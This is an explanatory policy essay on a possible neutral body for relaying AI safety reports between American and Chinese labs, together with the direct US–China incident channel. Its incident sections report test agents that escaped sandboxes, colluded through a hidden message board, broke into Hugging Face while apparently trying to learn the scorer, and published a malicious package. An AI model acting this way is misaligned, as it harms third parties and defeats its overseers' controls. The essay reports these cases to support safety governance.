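# Neutral intermediaries for sharing AI safety information between American and Chinese labs

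## What is a safety clearinghouse, and what would it pass on?

A safety clearinghouse is a body that receives safety information from several parties, processes it and passes it on under agreed rules. It is one kind of intermediary, a third party between the sender of a report and its receivers. In artificial intelligence, the parties would be frontier developers, or labs, which train models at or near the highest current capability. Most are American or Chinese companies. A neutral clearinghouse would let a lab in one country warn labs in the other about an accident or a dangerous new ability without revealing which lab sent the warning. No such body exists, although the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a direct channel between them for AI incidents.

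### The intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, AI agents (models that work through a task on their own, using tools such as a command line) attacked targets from inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It let METR, an outside evaluator, study the agents' transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for clues to how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's technical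 report counted 41 Hugging Face production workers (server processes) on which the agents had run code, and four private code repositories that they had downloaded.

Knowledge of all this spread slowly and in pieces.

| Date (2026) | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a makeshift message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to the message board again; the on-call staff advise that the test can go on |
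| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone or something has taken administrator control of Artifactory, an internal server for software packages |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent system of unknown origin |
| 20 July | OpenAI, following up an alert of the day before, connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
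| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

If OpenAI had sent a warning abroad on 6 July, a lab in Hangzhou that ran similar tests could have had it fifteen days before the public notice. The lab could have checked which services its sandboxes shared, searched its logs for messages between agents and, if it used Artifactory, cut the server off until a fix arrived. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) announced the fix on 27 July, three weeks after OpenAI's first report to the company. The details of that particular flaw would have been the first part of the warning to go out of date, however, because OpenAI blocked it within a day and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet by another route.

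The broader lesson stayed useful for longer, and there is unusually direct evidence of its value. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, a rival American lab, began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 141,006 test runs, the company found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organization's systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic found all three in one day, and the two victims it could reach had noticed nothing. OpenAI's agents had exploited unknown flaws, whereas Anthropic's had used a connection left open because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. Anthropic therefore needed a reason to look rather than technical detail from OpenAI, and a two-sentence message that named no company could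 have given it one.

It is less clear that OpenAI could have sent such a message in early July. OpenAI later wrote that the managers who handled the outage did not know the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. A report from them on 6 July would probably have described a compromised server and left out the part that mattered to other labs, so a clearinghouse could not have passed that part on.

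Chinese developers had a stake in the incident from the beginning. Z.ai, a Beijing lab, publishes its GLM models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters refused the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, took this as proof that sorting models into good and bad by country of origin can damage American security. Hugging Face seems to have used GLM-5.2 mostly to work out afterwards what had happened, as the newsletter ChinaTalk pointed out, so the claim that a Chinese model fended off the attack goes too far.

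### What the body would do

A clearinghouse receives, de-identifies and relays reports. When a report arrives, staff have to verify that it is genuine and separate what the sender has confirmed from what the sender suspects. ChinaTalk reports that a co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 asked for this separation in July, arguing that anyone can now use AI to produce a technical analysis that looks expert but is wrong.

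De-identification means removing or blurring details that would show who sent a report. In the imagined message of 6 July, the staff would take out the names of OpenAI, the model and the test, along with the exact dates. The remaining message might read, "Agents under test in a sealed environment took over a shared software server and left messages there for one another. Check any service that your own sandboxes share." Whether to name the server software is harder to decide. Labs that use it need to know, but before a repair exists, attackers could also use the name to work out where to look. The staff therefore also have to decide whom to tell first, which for a software flaw is normally the vendor.

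The clearinghouse would pass on four kinds of message. One kind reports incidents, which are events in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour caused harm or endangered people or property. The Hugging Face intrusion is a large example. Anthropic's search found a smaller one, in which a Claude model treated the live internet as part of an exercise and published a malicious software package. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

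A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, through luck or someone's intervention. ChinaTalk gives an example from April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had broken out of a test sandbox, reached the internet and emailed one of the company's researchers. OpenAI's outage of 4 July also counted as a near miss, at least at the time. On 6 July it looked like a broken server that staff had repaired, but within a week agents in the same series of tests were inside another company's systems. Because an event's classification can change after the first report, a clearinghouse would need a way for senders to add to their reports anonymously.

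Safety findings are research or test results about a risk or a safeguard, and do not depend on any single event. OpenAI's investigation produced several. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that set. Another lab can use this finding by removing impossible tasks or training its models to stop when they meet one. OpenAI also found that its ordinary ChatGPT instructions and tooling could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. It estimated that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it had improved its monitors with this incident in mind before making that estimate.

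A capability warning is a notice that a model can do something dangerous, or soon will. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) warns that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon reach comparable ability to find and exploit security weaknesses. Such a notice is valuable because it gives people time to prepare. Defenders, for instance, need time to patch software flaws, and the research group Epoch AI counted about 2,500 serious ones published by notable organizations in July 2026, about five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

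A clearinghouse would have plenty of incidents to pass on. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of other cases of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, and was urging labs to log them systematically and investigate the worst.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are American developers, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. The distinction helps define what a clearinghouse is for. Information sharing is continuous, runs in all directions, and is meant for learning and prevention. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority of an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering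 from it in real time, and is mostly done by the affected company's own people.

The events of July 2026 included some incident reporting, response and information sharing. Hugging Face went to the police and other law enforcement agencies, which comes closest to incident reporting. On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face responded together by comparing the credentials that the agents had taken. Anthropic searched its records because of what OpenAI had published, which shows what information sharing can do.

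A clearinghouse is for sharing information. A lab may send it news of an incident, but doing so does not fulfil any legal duty to notify a regulator. A clearinghouse is also poorly suited to incident response. A company holding another's stolen passwords, for example, should call that company at once, and each must know who the other is. The Forum considers voluntary sharing better for near misses and early signals, most of which fall below any sensible threshold for mandatory reporting. It also warns that companies will limit what they share if joining a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting duties. This is a particular risk for a body that deals with two governments.

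### Why a lab might keep quiet

If a warning is worth *v* to each of *n* other labs and its sender loses *c* by sharing it, the labs as a group gain whenever *nv* is greater than *c*. But the sender bears all of *c* and receives none of *nv*. It can hope that other labs will return the favour, and that fewer accidents elsewhere will spare it some harm or regulation. Unless those hoped-for benefits outweigh *c*, it is sensible for each lab to stay silent, even when sharing would leave the labs as a group better off. De-identification is an attempt to reduce *c*.

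Labs can suffer in several ways when their safety problems become known, as events in 2026 showed. In June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models after it received reports of a way around one model's safety filters, according to Fortune (2026). A lab can thus lose its market when a weakness becomes known, whoever reveals it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two days after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and named the intrusion as an example of the danger. ChinaTalk found that state-led channels on the Chinese platform Weibo promoted a hashtag about OpenAI losing control of its model.

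Trade secrets also limit what can be shared. OpenAI kept the right to redact non-public information from METR's report and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting decisions.

American labs do sometimes disclose incidents despite these drawbacks, but they choose when to do so and how to word it. Anthropic published three incidents that no outsider had traced to it. OpenAI's case is more mixed, since it spoke after its victim had gone public, and the warning signs of May and June came out only in August.

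A lab has more to lose from sharing safety information when the recipient is a rival under a rival government. Lv and Zhang's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* reports that Anthropic accused the three labs in February 2026 of "industrial-scale distillation attacks". Distillation is the training of one model on another's answers. By April, according to a Bloomberg story that Fudan University cites, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum to curb Chinese competitors. A company that regards the recipient as a thief will count some of the recipient's gain as its own loss. In late August a commentary channel of China's state broadcaster argued, in a piece that ChinaTalk translated, that if an American company defines what counts as safe, its competitors will always be judged unsafe. A Chinese lab might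 therefore distrust an American warning even when it is accurate, and would have its own reasons not to send one.

### Who could send a report

Few companies could send information through a clearinghouse. The Frontier Model Forum listed six members in May 2026: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which makes the Grok models, was not a member. The strongest public models at the end of 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

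On the Chinese side, Lynskey's *LLM History Series* lists five large technology companies, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Huawei, and five start-ups, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. Some of the ten are closer to the frontier than others. Several release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes such Chinese models as unavoidable in global competition.

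That makes seventeen companies at most, and the details of a report can quickly narrow down which one sent it. For example, perhaps only three or four of them could have had a near miss with an unreleased model stronger than any on the market.

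## Why use an intermediary when a direct US–China channel has been agreed?

The obvious alternative to a clearinghouse is for the two governments to pass warnings on themselves, since there are few possible senders and all are in the United States or China. In September 2026 the governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The remaining role for an intermediary depends on what the channel will carry, and the governments have published very little about it.

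### What the governments agreed

The agreement grew out of two summits. President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry then announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Fudan University cites a Reuters report that the two countries' trade negotiators took over most of the coordination on AI. An earlier round, after the 2023 San Francisco summit, had followed the pattern of diplomacy and scientific exchange.

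Bessent proposed an incident alert system at a meeting with Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. The next day, Bessent told an American business channel that the two sides had agreed on a hotline or "incident line", according to Phoenix Television's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). The Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) was vaguer, describing candid and constructive exchanges during consultations on trade.

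Xi Jinping was in Washington later that week, and each government published its own list of results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) came out late on Friday 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) followed on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, which are nearly identical. The Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese wrote "AI". The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

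Both passages cover the incident channel in one sentence, and neither defines an incident. AI is seventh of the eight items in the Chinese list. The Chinese ministry separately addressed a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, which suggests that the AI channel will be civilian, though neither government said so.

The governments also seem to want the channel for somewhat different reasons. At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested that the channel reflected American thinking more than Chinese, because it was limited to safety and to warnings between particular parties. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that the Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that the United Nations should remain the main forum for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States.

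### Is the channel working yet?

By early December 2026, neither government appeared to have announced that the November exchange had taken place. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as upcoming. In Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no date for the session and no public information about who would staff the channel, which events would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert.

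Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and discussed AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent the next day as saying they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent counted this among the trip's major achievements, but the report mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor any progress on the channel. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the dialogue as scheduled for November. Officials may have met without publicity. If they didn't, the next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

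Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a commentary from a channel of China's state broadcaster, reports that the September talks were too short to cover specifics. It lists what the next round should settle, including what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report, how quickly it must report them, and what happens if it doesn't.

The trade negotiators' role also exposes the channel to trade disputes. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The US Commerce Department again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. These disputes have not stopped the talks on AI, but officials bargaining over tariffs and chips could easily start using an AI warning line as leverage.

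### The case for keeping it to two

Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote after the Beijing summit but before the September agreement. They propose a bilateral, voluntary, civilian-run channel for urgent AI incidents. They argue for limiting it to the United States and China because the two countries lead in frontier AI, and because a small group is easier to coordinate and has fewer competing political agendas.

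These reasons count against a neutral third party as well as against extra member states. Suppose an American model escapes from a test and begins to damage hospital networks in China. Beijing would need to know whose model it is, whether the Americans are trying to stop it and whether they sent it on purpose. De-identification would hide whose model it is, and a clearinghouse could not answer the other two questions with authority, since only the American government can speak for its own intentions. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes's summary, that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. LaRoche's model is the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow, which were also direct.

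A neutral body would also have to find a host, staff and money, and agree on rules with both governments, before it could carry any messages. It would be one more place from which secrets could leak. It would also need at least the tacit consent of both governments to deal with their labs. If the governments trust each other enough to consent, they can presumably talk directly; otherwise, they may well forbid the labs to take part.

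The rest of the IAPS design aims to make the channel easy to join. It would carry facts about incidents and impose no enforceable duties. It would cover risks that both sides share, such as theft of a model by criminals, loss of control or an accident that crosses borders, and leave hostile acts by states to other forums. Officials would use it regularly for routine exchanges, so that they would be familiar with it before the first emergency. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies as hosts because they expect military ones to be more sensitive to political shocks. For the American side, they suggest the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with frontier developers. For the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead AI regulator.

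They also answer the worry that China would demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier bilateral arrangements. They argue that neither side can extract concessions by threatening to leave the channel if both expect to gain about equally from it. They cite two signs that both sides are coming to expect this: an American executive order on the oversight of frontier models, issued after the limited release of Anthropic's Mythos, and Xi's recent warnings about "technological loss of control". China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

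This case is convincing for an emergency between states, but weaker on whether the arrangement can stay voluntary, since the Yuyuan Tantian commentary calls for reporting requirements with some consequence for breaking them. The IAPS paper also acknowledges that domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped in both countries. A government can pass on only what it knows, and in early July 2026 even OpenAI's managers did not understand what their agents had been doing.

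### Hotlines that nobody answered

The United States and China already have a hotline between their capitals and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries, and their 2015 agreement on cyber espionage provided for another hotline. Elmgren and Koh find the first two unsuitable for AI, partly because the people at either end lack the expertise to judge a technical report. Calls on the military link also require 48 hours' notice.

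A bigger problem is that China has left these lines unused in the situations they were meant for. It did not answer calls on the line between the capitals after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. Calls went unanswered again in April 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The defence line went unused in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. China had not formally suspended the line on either occasion, but after Pelosi's visit it cancelled several other military dialogues in protest, which Elmgren and Koh believe made the line effectively unusable.

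An intermediary probably would not have done better. In all four cases the Americans had a working way to reach Beijing, but Chinese leaders either did not want to talk or had not yet decided what to say. A Swiss or Singaporean official could have delivered a message to the foreign ministry, but it would probably have gone unanswered for as long as the phone calls did. The cancelled dialogues are also discouraging, because they show that China will break off contacts unrelated to the dispute. Beijing could easily suspend Chinese labs' participation in a clearinghouse too.

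One real advantage of an intermediary is that its messages need no reply. A hotline call fails if nobody answers, but a lab can read a notice about shared servers in test environments and act on it without telling anyone. Sending such a notice also concedes nothing in a dispute over a bombing or a balloon. An intermediary would not have helped in 1999 or 2001, when each side wanted an explanation from the other, but it could let labs keep sharing ordinary safety lessons during a bad month in relations, provided that neither government had ordered its labs to withdraw.

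Four failures are also weak evidence of how often the lines have worked, because routine calls that went through do not make the news and Elmgren and Koh do not count them. They propose using the new channel so regularly that silence would be noticeable. That might help, although meeting regularly did not keep the military dialogues going in 2022.

### Other ways to pass on a warning

Labs could also do without both governments and intermediaries, either by contacting one another privately or by publishing what they find.

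Private contact is the fastest route when two companies share a problem. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials within a day of establishing what had happened. But an American lab that calls a Chinese one reveals its identity and has to trust a competitor that it may recently have accused of copying its models. The political climate makes such calls harder. ABC News' *Trump administration issues new warning to US companies about risks in China* (2026) reports that on 30 November the US government issued a stark new warning to American companies operating in China. A cautious company lawyer would probably advise an engineer not to call a Chinese lab about a security failure. Even a successful call would inform only one other lab.

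An intermediary would not improve on publication for sharing a finding that can be made public. Suppose an independent research group found that an open-weight Chinese model sometimes reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would shape future models. A model with bad goals could use such reasoning to preserve those goals, so any developer that trains models in a similar way would have reason to look for the behaviour. If the group published its finding, every lab and both governments could read about it on the same day.

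But such a group would be unusually well placed to publish. It would not have made the model, so it would have little to lose by reporting a flaw, while a lab reporting one in its own product has far more to lose. It could also download the model and study it without depending on the developer for access. The most capable American models are closed, so a Chinese evaluator could not study one nearly as freely. Outsiders also cannot find a near miss in a company's internal tests, because the evidence is in the company's logs. Some warnings are also unsafe to publish, such as a notice of an unpatched software flaw or a capability warning from which a criminal could learn which model to try.

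| Route | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct channel | Serious incidents that could need action by governments or look like an attack | Depends on political relations and on what each government knows |
| Private contact between labs | An urgent problem that two companies share | Exposes the sender, and other labs learn nothing |
| Open publication | Findings that anyone may safely read | Names the developer, and attackers can read it too |
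| Clearinghouse | Lessons that a lab would share only without its name | Does not exist yet, and would need both governments to tolerate it |

### What remains for an intermediary

Much of what happened in July 2026 would fall below the threshold of a crisis line. Elmgren and Koh count an event as an AI incident only if it endangers life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response, and they exclude problems that develop slowly. OpenAI's compromised server on 6 July, which its staff had already repaired, would not have qualified. The break-in at Hugging Face a week later is a doubtful case, since the two companies handled much of the response themselves. The three incidents Anthropic found in its own records would almost certainly not have qualified, and neither would its model's escape from a sandbox in April, which led to nothing worse than an unexpected email. Yet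 other labs had the most to learn from these events.

Governments could set a lower threshold, but then the number of offices on the route would matter. With the hosts that IAPS suggests, a report from OpenAI would pass through CAISI, the State Department, the Chinese foreign ministry and the CAC before it reached a lab in Hangzhou. If each office independently forwarded 80% of minor reports, about 41% (0.8⁴) would arrive. The 80% rate is invented, but officials have good reasons to hold back a minor report, such as avoiding embarrassment to a national company or hiding how capable its models are. If a clearinghouse were the only office on the route, 80% would arrive. That advantage shrinks if the clearinghouse works through a national node in each country, a body that deals with it on behalf of local labs. Three offices would then handle each report, and about 51% would arrive.

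The case for an intermediary is less clear for safety findings. If the dialogue shares testing methods, as Bessent said it would, governments will exchange some of the material that a clearinghouse might otherwise carry. The routine exchanges in the IAPS design could cover more of it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that cooperation might start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and de-identified findings fit this description well. But Chan also warns, according to EconoTimes's summary, that distrust between the governments could get in the way. And officials can exchange only the findings that reach them, while labs hold many that they have not shown to any government.

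Labs sometimes deliberately withhold findings from their own governments. The agencies with enough AI expertise to run the direct channel are also the ones labs depend on. CAISI tests American models before release under agreements with their developers, and the CAC oversees the security assessments required of Chinese models. A Chinese lab that reports a near miss to the CAC is admitting it to the agency that can delay its next product. American labs also have reason for caution after the government acted against two Anthropic models in June. A report that a lab will not give to its own government cannot enter a channel between governments, but an intermediary could carry it, at least in principle.

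The most delicate part of the case for a clearinghouse is that labs would be telling a foreign body what they had hidden from their own governments. This would look disloyal in Washington and worse in Beijing, and a Chinese company would be very unlikely to do it without permission. The arrangement could work only if both governments knowingly let their labs send such reports and accepted that they would receive the lessons without learning which lab they came from. They might accept this for minor events that they would otherwise not hear about, but probably not for a theft of model weights or a model that had escaped control, which should go through the direct channel anyway.

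Any such body would also have to suit two governments that want different things from international cooperation on AI. China favours the United Nations, while Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A clearinghouse that only carried messages and set no rules would not directly conflict with either position. Third parties already do related work on a small scale. Yuyuan Tantian interviewed people from several organizations that go back and forth between the two countries, and a leading participant in their unofficial dialogues.

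The same commentary argues that without notifications nobody can build the record of cases needed to see how the risks are changing. A clearinghouse could start that record with events too small for the direct channel. A few dozen near misses, with names removed and sorted by what went wrong, would give officials real examples to use when deciding which incidents deserve a call.

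## How would a report travel from one lab to its rivals?

Nobody appears to have published a complete design for a neutral body that carries AI safety reports between American and Chinese labs. Researchers have proposed several of its parts, mostly for use inside one country or between two governments. Anyone building one would have to combine those parts and borrow the rest from older reporting systems.

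### What people have proposed

The idea of a multilateral body for AI incidents goes back at least to a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. In the proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) list incident sharing among the steps that could make states less suspicious of one another. They write that it "may require a multilateral entity" to coordinate the collection of reports, and compare that entity to a computer emergency response team (CERT), which handles cyber incidents for a country or an organization. They do not say who would host it or how a report would move through it. They also leave open what counts as an incident, why a company would join, and how to ensure accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. None of the named authors belonged to a Chinese institution.

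Two months later the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a summary of a plan for an expert panel modelled on the UN's climate panel. In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) wanted the panel to assess what AI systems can do and how risky they are. It would have no power to regulate, and it would protect companies' intellectual property so that they would be comfortable sharing detailed information. A clearinghouse would need both features. But the panel would write periodic assessments for policymakers and the public, and the summary describes no procedure for sending an urgent warning from one lab to another.

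The most detailed design is for use within the United States. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 experts for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which proposes an "information clearinghouse" for reports of dangerous model abilities. Labs, outside testers and other "finders" would report to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", including government agencies, AI companies and firms that make synthetic DNA.

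The proposals that do include China leave out the third party. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends a standing dialogue in which the two governments would agree on definitions, routinely exchange information, set up notification procedures and review incidents. It would be modeled on an existing arrangement for the two countries' militaries to consult on safety at sea. An undated memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, is also limited to the two countries, as its title indicates. The single sentence from the 2023 workshop is therefore about as close as anyone has come to proposing a neutral relay.

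### Four ways to build it

The simplest intermediary is a postbox. A lab encrypts its report so that only the other labs can open it, and the postbox forwards it without the sender's address. The sender has to trust the operator with very little, since a spy in the office would learn only that a certain lab sent something at a certain time. The receivers have to take far more on trust, because they cannot tell whether a report is accurate or whether a competitor wrote it to make their engineers look for a flaw that does not exist. The sender also has to remove identifying details from the report, and people who know an incident well may be poor judges of what an outsider could guess from it.

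An analyst body checks each report and writes a summary for the other labs. It can correct mistakes, ask for missing details and notice when two reports describe the same event. But a lab that reports has to trust the staff with its name and with the facts most likely to embarrass it. The labs that receive the summary have to trust that it is honest, and both governments will want to know who the analysts are.

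Each lab reports to a national node, an official body in its own country, and a hub that deals only with the nodes passes messages between them. Governments would probably prefer this arrangement to the others because each could decide what information leaves its country. Labs might like it least, since they would have to confide in their country's node.

Some of what national nodes would need already exists. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. The United States began to design a process in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. A White House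 task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It put Emil Michael, a senior official in the Department of War, in charge of working out how.

That choice could make a hub harder to run. Elmgren and Koh wanted civilian agencies at both ends of the direct channel, and a Chinese lab may hesitate to describe a near miss to a system whose American end answers to the military. A hub with two nodes also cannot hide the sender's country from the nodes, because any report the American node receives but did not send must have come from China.

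An investigator goes further than the other designs by examining serious events itself. The closest precedent is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, conducted by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They published their findings five weeks after OpenAI's public announcement. GovAI, an AI governance research group, argues in its September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that such voluntary investigations produced useful lessons but were too limited in scope. It recommends that the law require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

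Investigating labs in both countries would be harder than having an American team spend six days in San Francisco. A team that Beijing trusted would have to read an American lab's logs, and a team that Washington trusted would have to read a Chinese lab's logs in Hangzhou or Beijing. Neither seems likely soon. Each country could instead approve its own investigators and send only their findings to the clearinghouse, but each side would then have to accept the other's findings without checking them.

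### From intake to deletion

An analyst body is the least intrusive of the four intermediaries that could check a report before rivals act on it. No author has described how it would work between the United States and China, but the parts of the procedure are familiar.

The reporting lab first fills in a form on its own machines and encrypts it before sending it. On the form, staff separate what they have confirmed from what they suspect, and say whether the danger is continuing. The lab can explain the cause later. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished analysis lead to premature and unreliable reports.

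**Authentication.** Staff would check that the report really came from the lab. Each lab could register a few contacts and a digital signing key in advance, and an analyst would call one of the contacts on a known number. The analyst would then replace the lab's name with a case number. Only two or three people would have access to the list that matches labs to case numbers.

Analysts triage each report by deciding where it belongs. If an attack is under way, they tell the sender to call the victim directly. They send reports of software flaws to the vendor first, and reports of a stolen model, or one that has escaped control, to the direct channel. Clear definitions matter because O'Brien and colleagues expect that vague ones would lead companies to report too much, to avoid liability for staying silent, or too little, for fear that a report isn't legally protected.

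**Questions to the sender.** First reports leave things out, sometimes because the sender has not noticed them. If OpenAI had reported its broken server on 6 July, an analyst might have asked what the agents were using it for, and the managers could then have checked.

**De-identification.** An analyst writes a new summary of the report without the details that could identify the sender, and the sender approves the wording before anyone else sees it.

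Each report needs separate grades for severity and urgency. A flaw that nearly caused a disaster but no longer exists is severe without being urgent. A stolen password that still works may be a minor problem that needs immediate action.

**Release.** The notice goes to named safety and security staff at every participating lab at the same time, so neither country gets a head start. The Forum's members allow one another to use shared information only for listed safety purposes, such as improving safeguards or detecting threats. A clearinghouse could copy that rule, but it would struggle to find out whether a lab in the other country had broken it.

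**Feedback.** Labs that receive a report tell the clearinghouse whether they found the same problem, and the clearinghouse gives the sender the total without naming the labs. If the sender learns that three other labs had the same flaw in their test environments, it has some reason to report again.

After a fixed period, the staff destroy the original report and the entry that links it to a lab, and keep only the summary. This prevents a thief or a court from obtaining the original from the clearinghouse, but it also means nobody can check the original there to correct an error. Labs would still keep their own records, and GovAI wants the law to specify what data they must preserve.

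### The Hugging Face intrusion, hour by hour

The break-in of July 2026 is a good test of this procedure because two companies knew different parts of what happened. Suppose Hugging Face had belonged to the scheme and sent a report at 9 a.m. on Tuesday 14 July, the day after the agents' break-in ended. The times below are invented and assume that analysts are on duty around the clock.

| Step | Finished by | What the staff would do |
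|---|---|---|
| Intake | 14 July, 09:00 | Receive a report that an AI agent system has entered production servers and reached internal datasets and credentials |
| Authentication | 10:00 | Call back a registered contact at Hugging Face |
| Triage | 11:00 | Treat the case as urgent, because nobody knows who sent the agents and the stolen credentials may still work |
| Questions | 17:00 | Ask how the intruder got in and what suggests an AI system rather than a person |
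| De-identification | 20:00 | Write a notice about "a technology company" and have Hugging Face approve it |
| Grading | 21:00 | Mark it as moderately severe and very urgent |
| Release | 22:00 | Send it to all labs and ask each to check whether its own agents have reached the internet |
| Feedback | 16 July, 22:00 | Collect the labs' answers |
| Deletion | 12 October | Destroy the original report, 90 days after release |

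The notice would have gone out thirteen hours after the report came in, giving the other labs less than two days' lead before Hugging Face told the public on 16 July. If OpenAI had sent a report when it recognized its own agents, the lead would have been even shorter, because it went public a day later. A clearinghouse saves little time when companies are willing to publish this fast.

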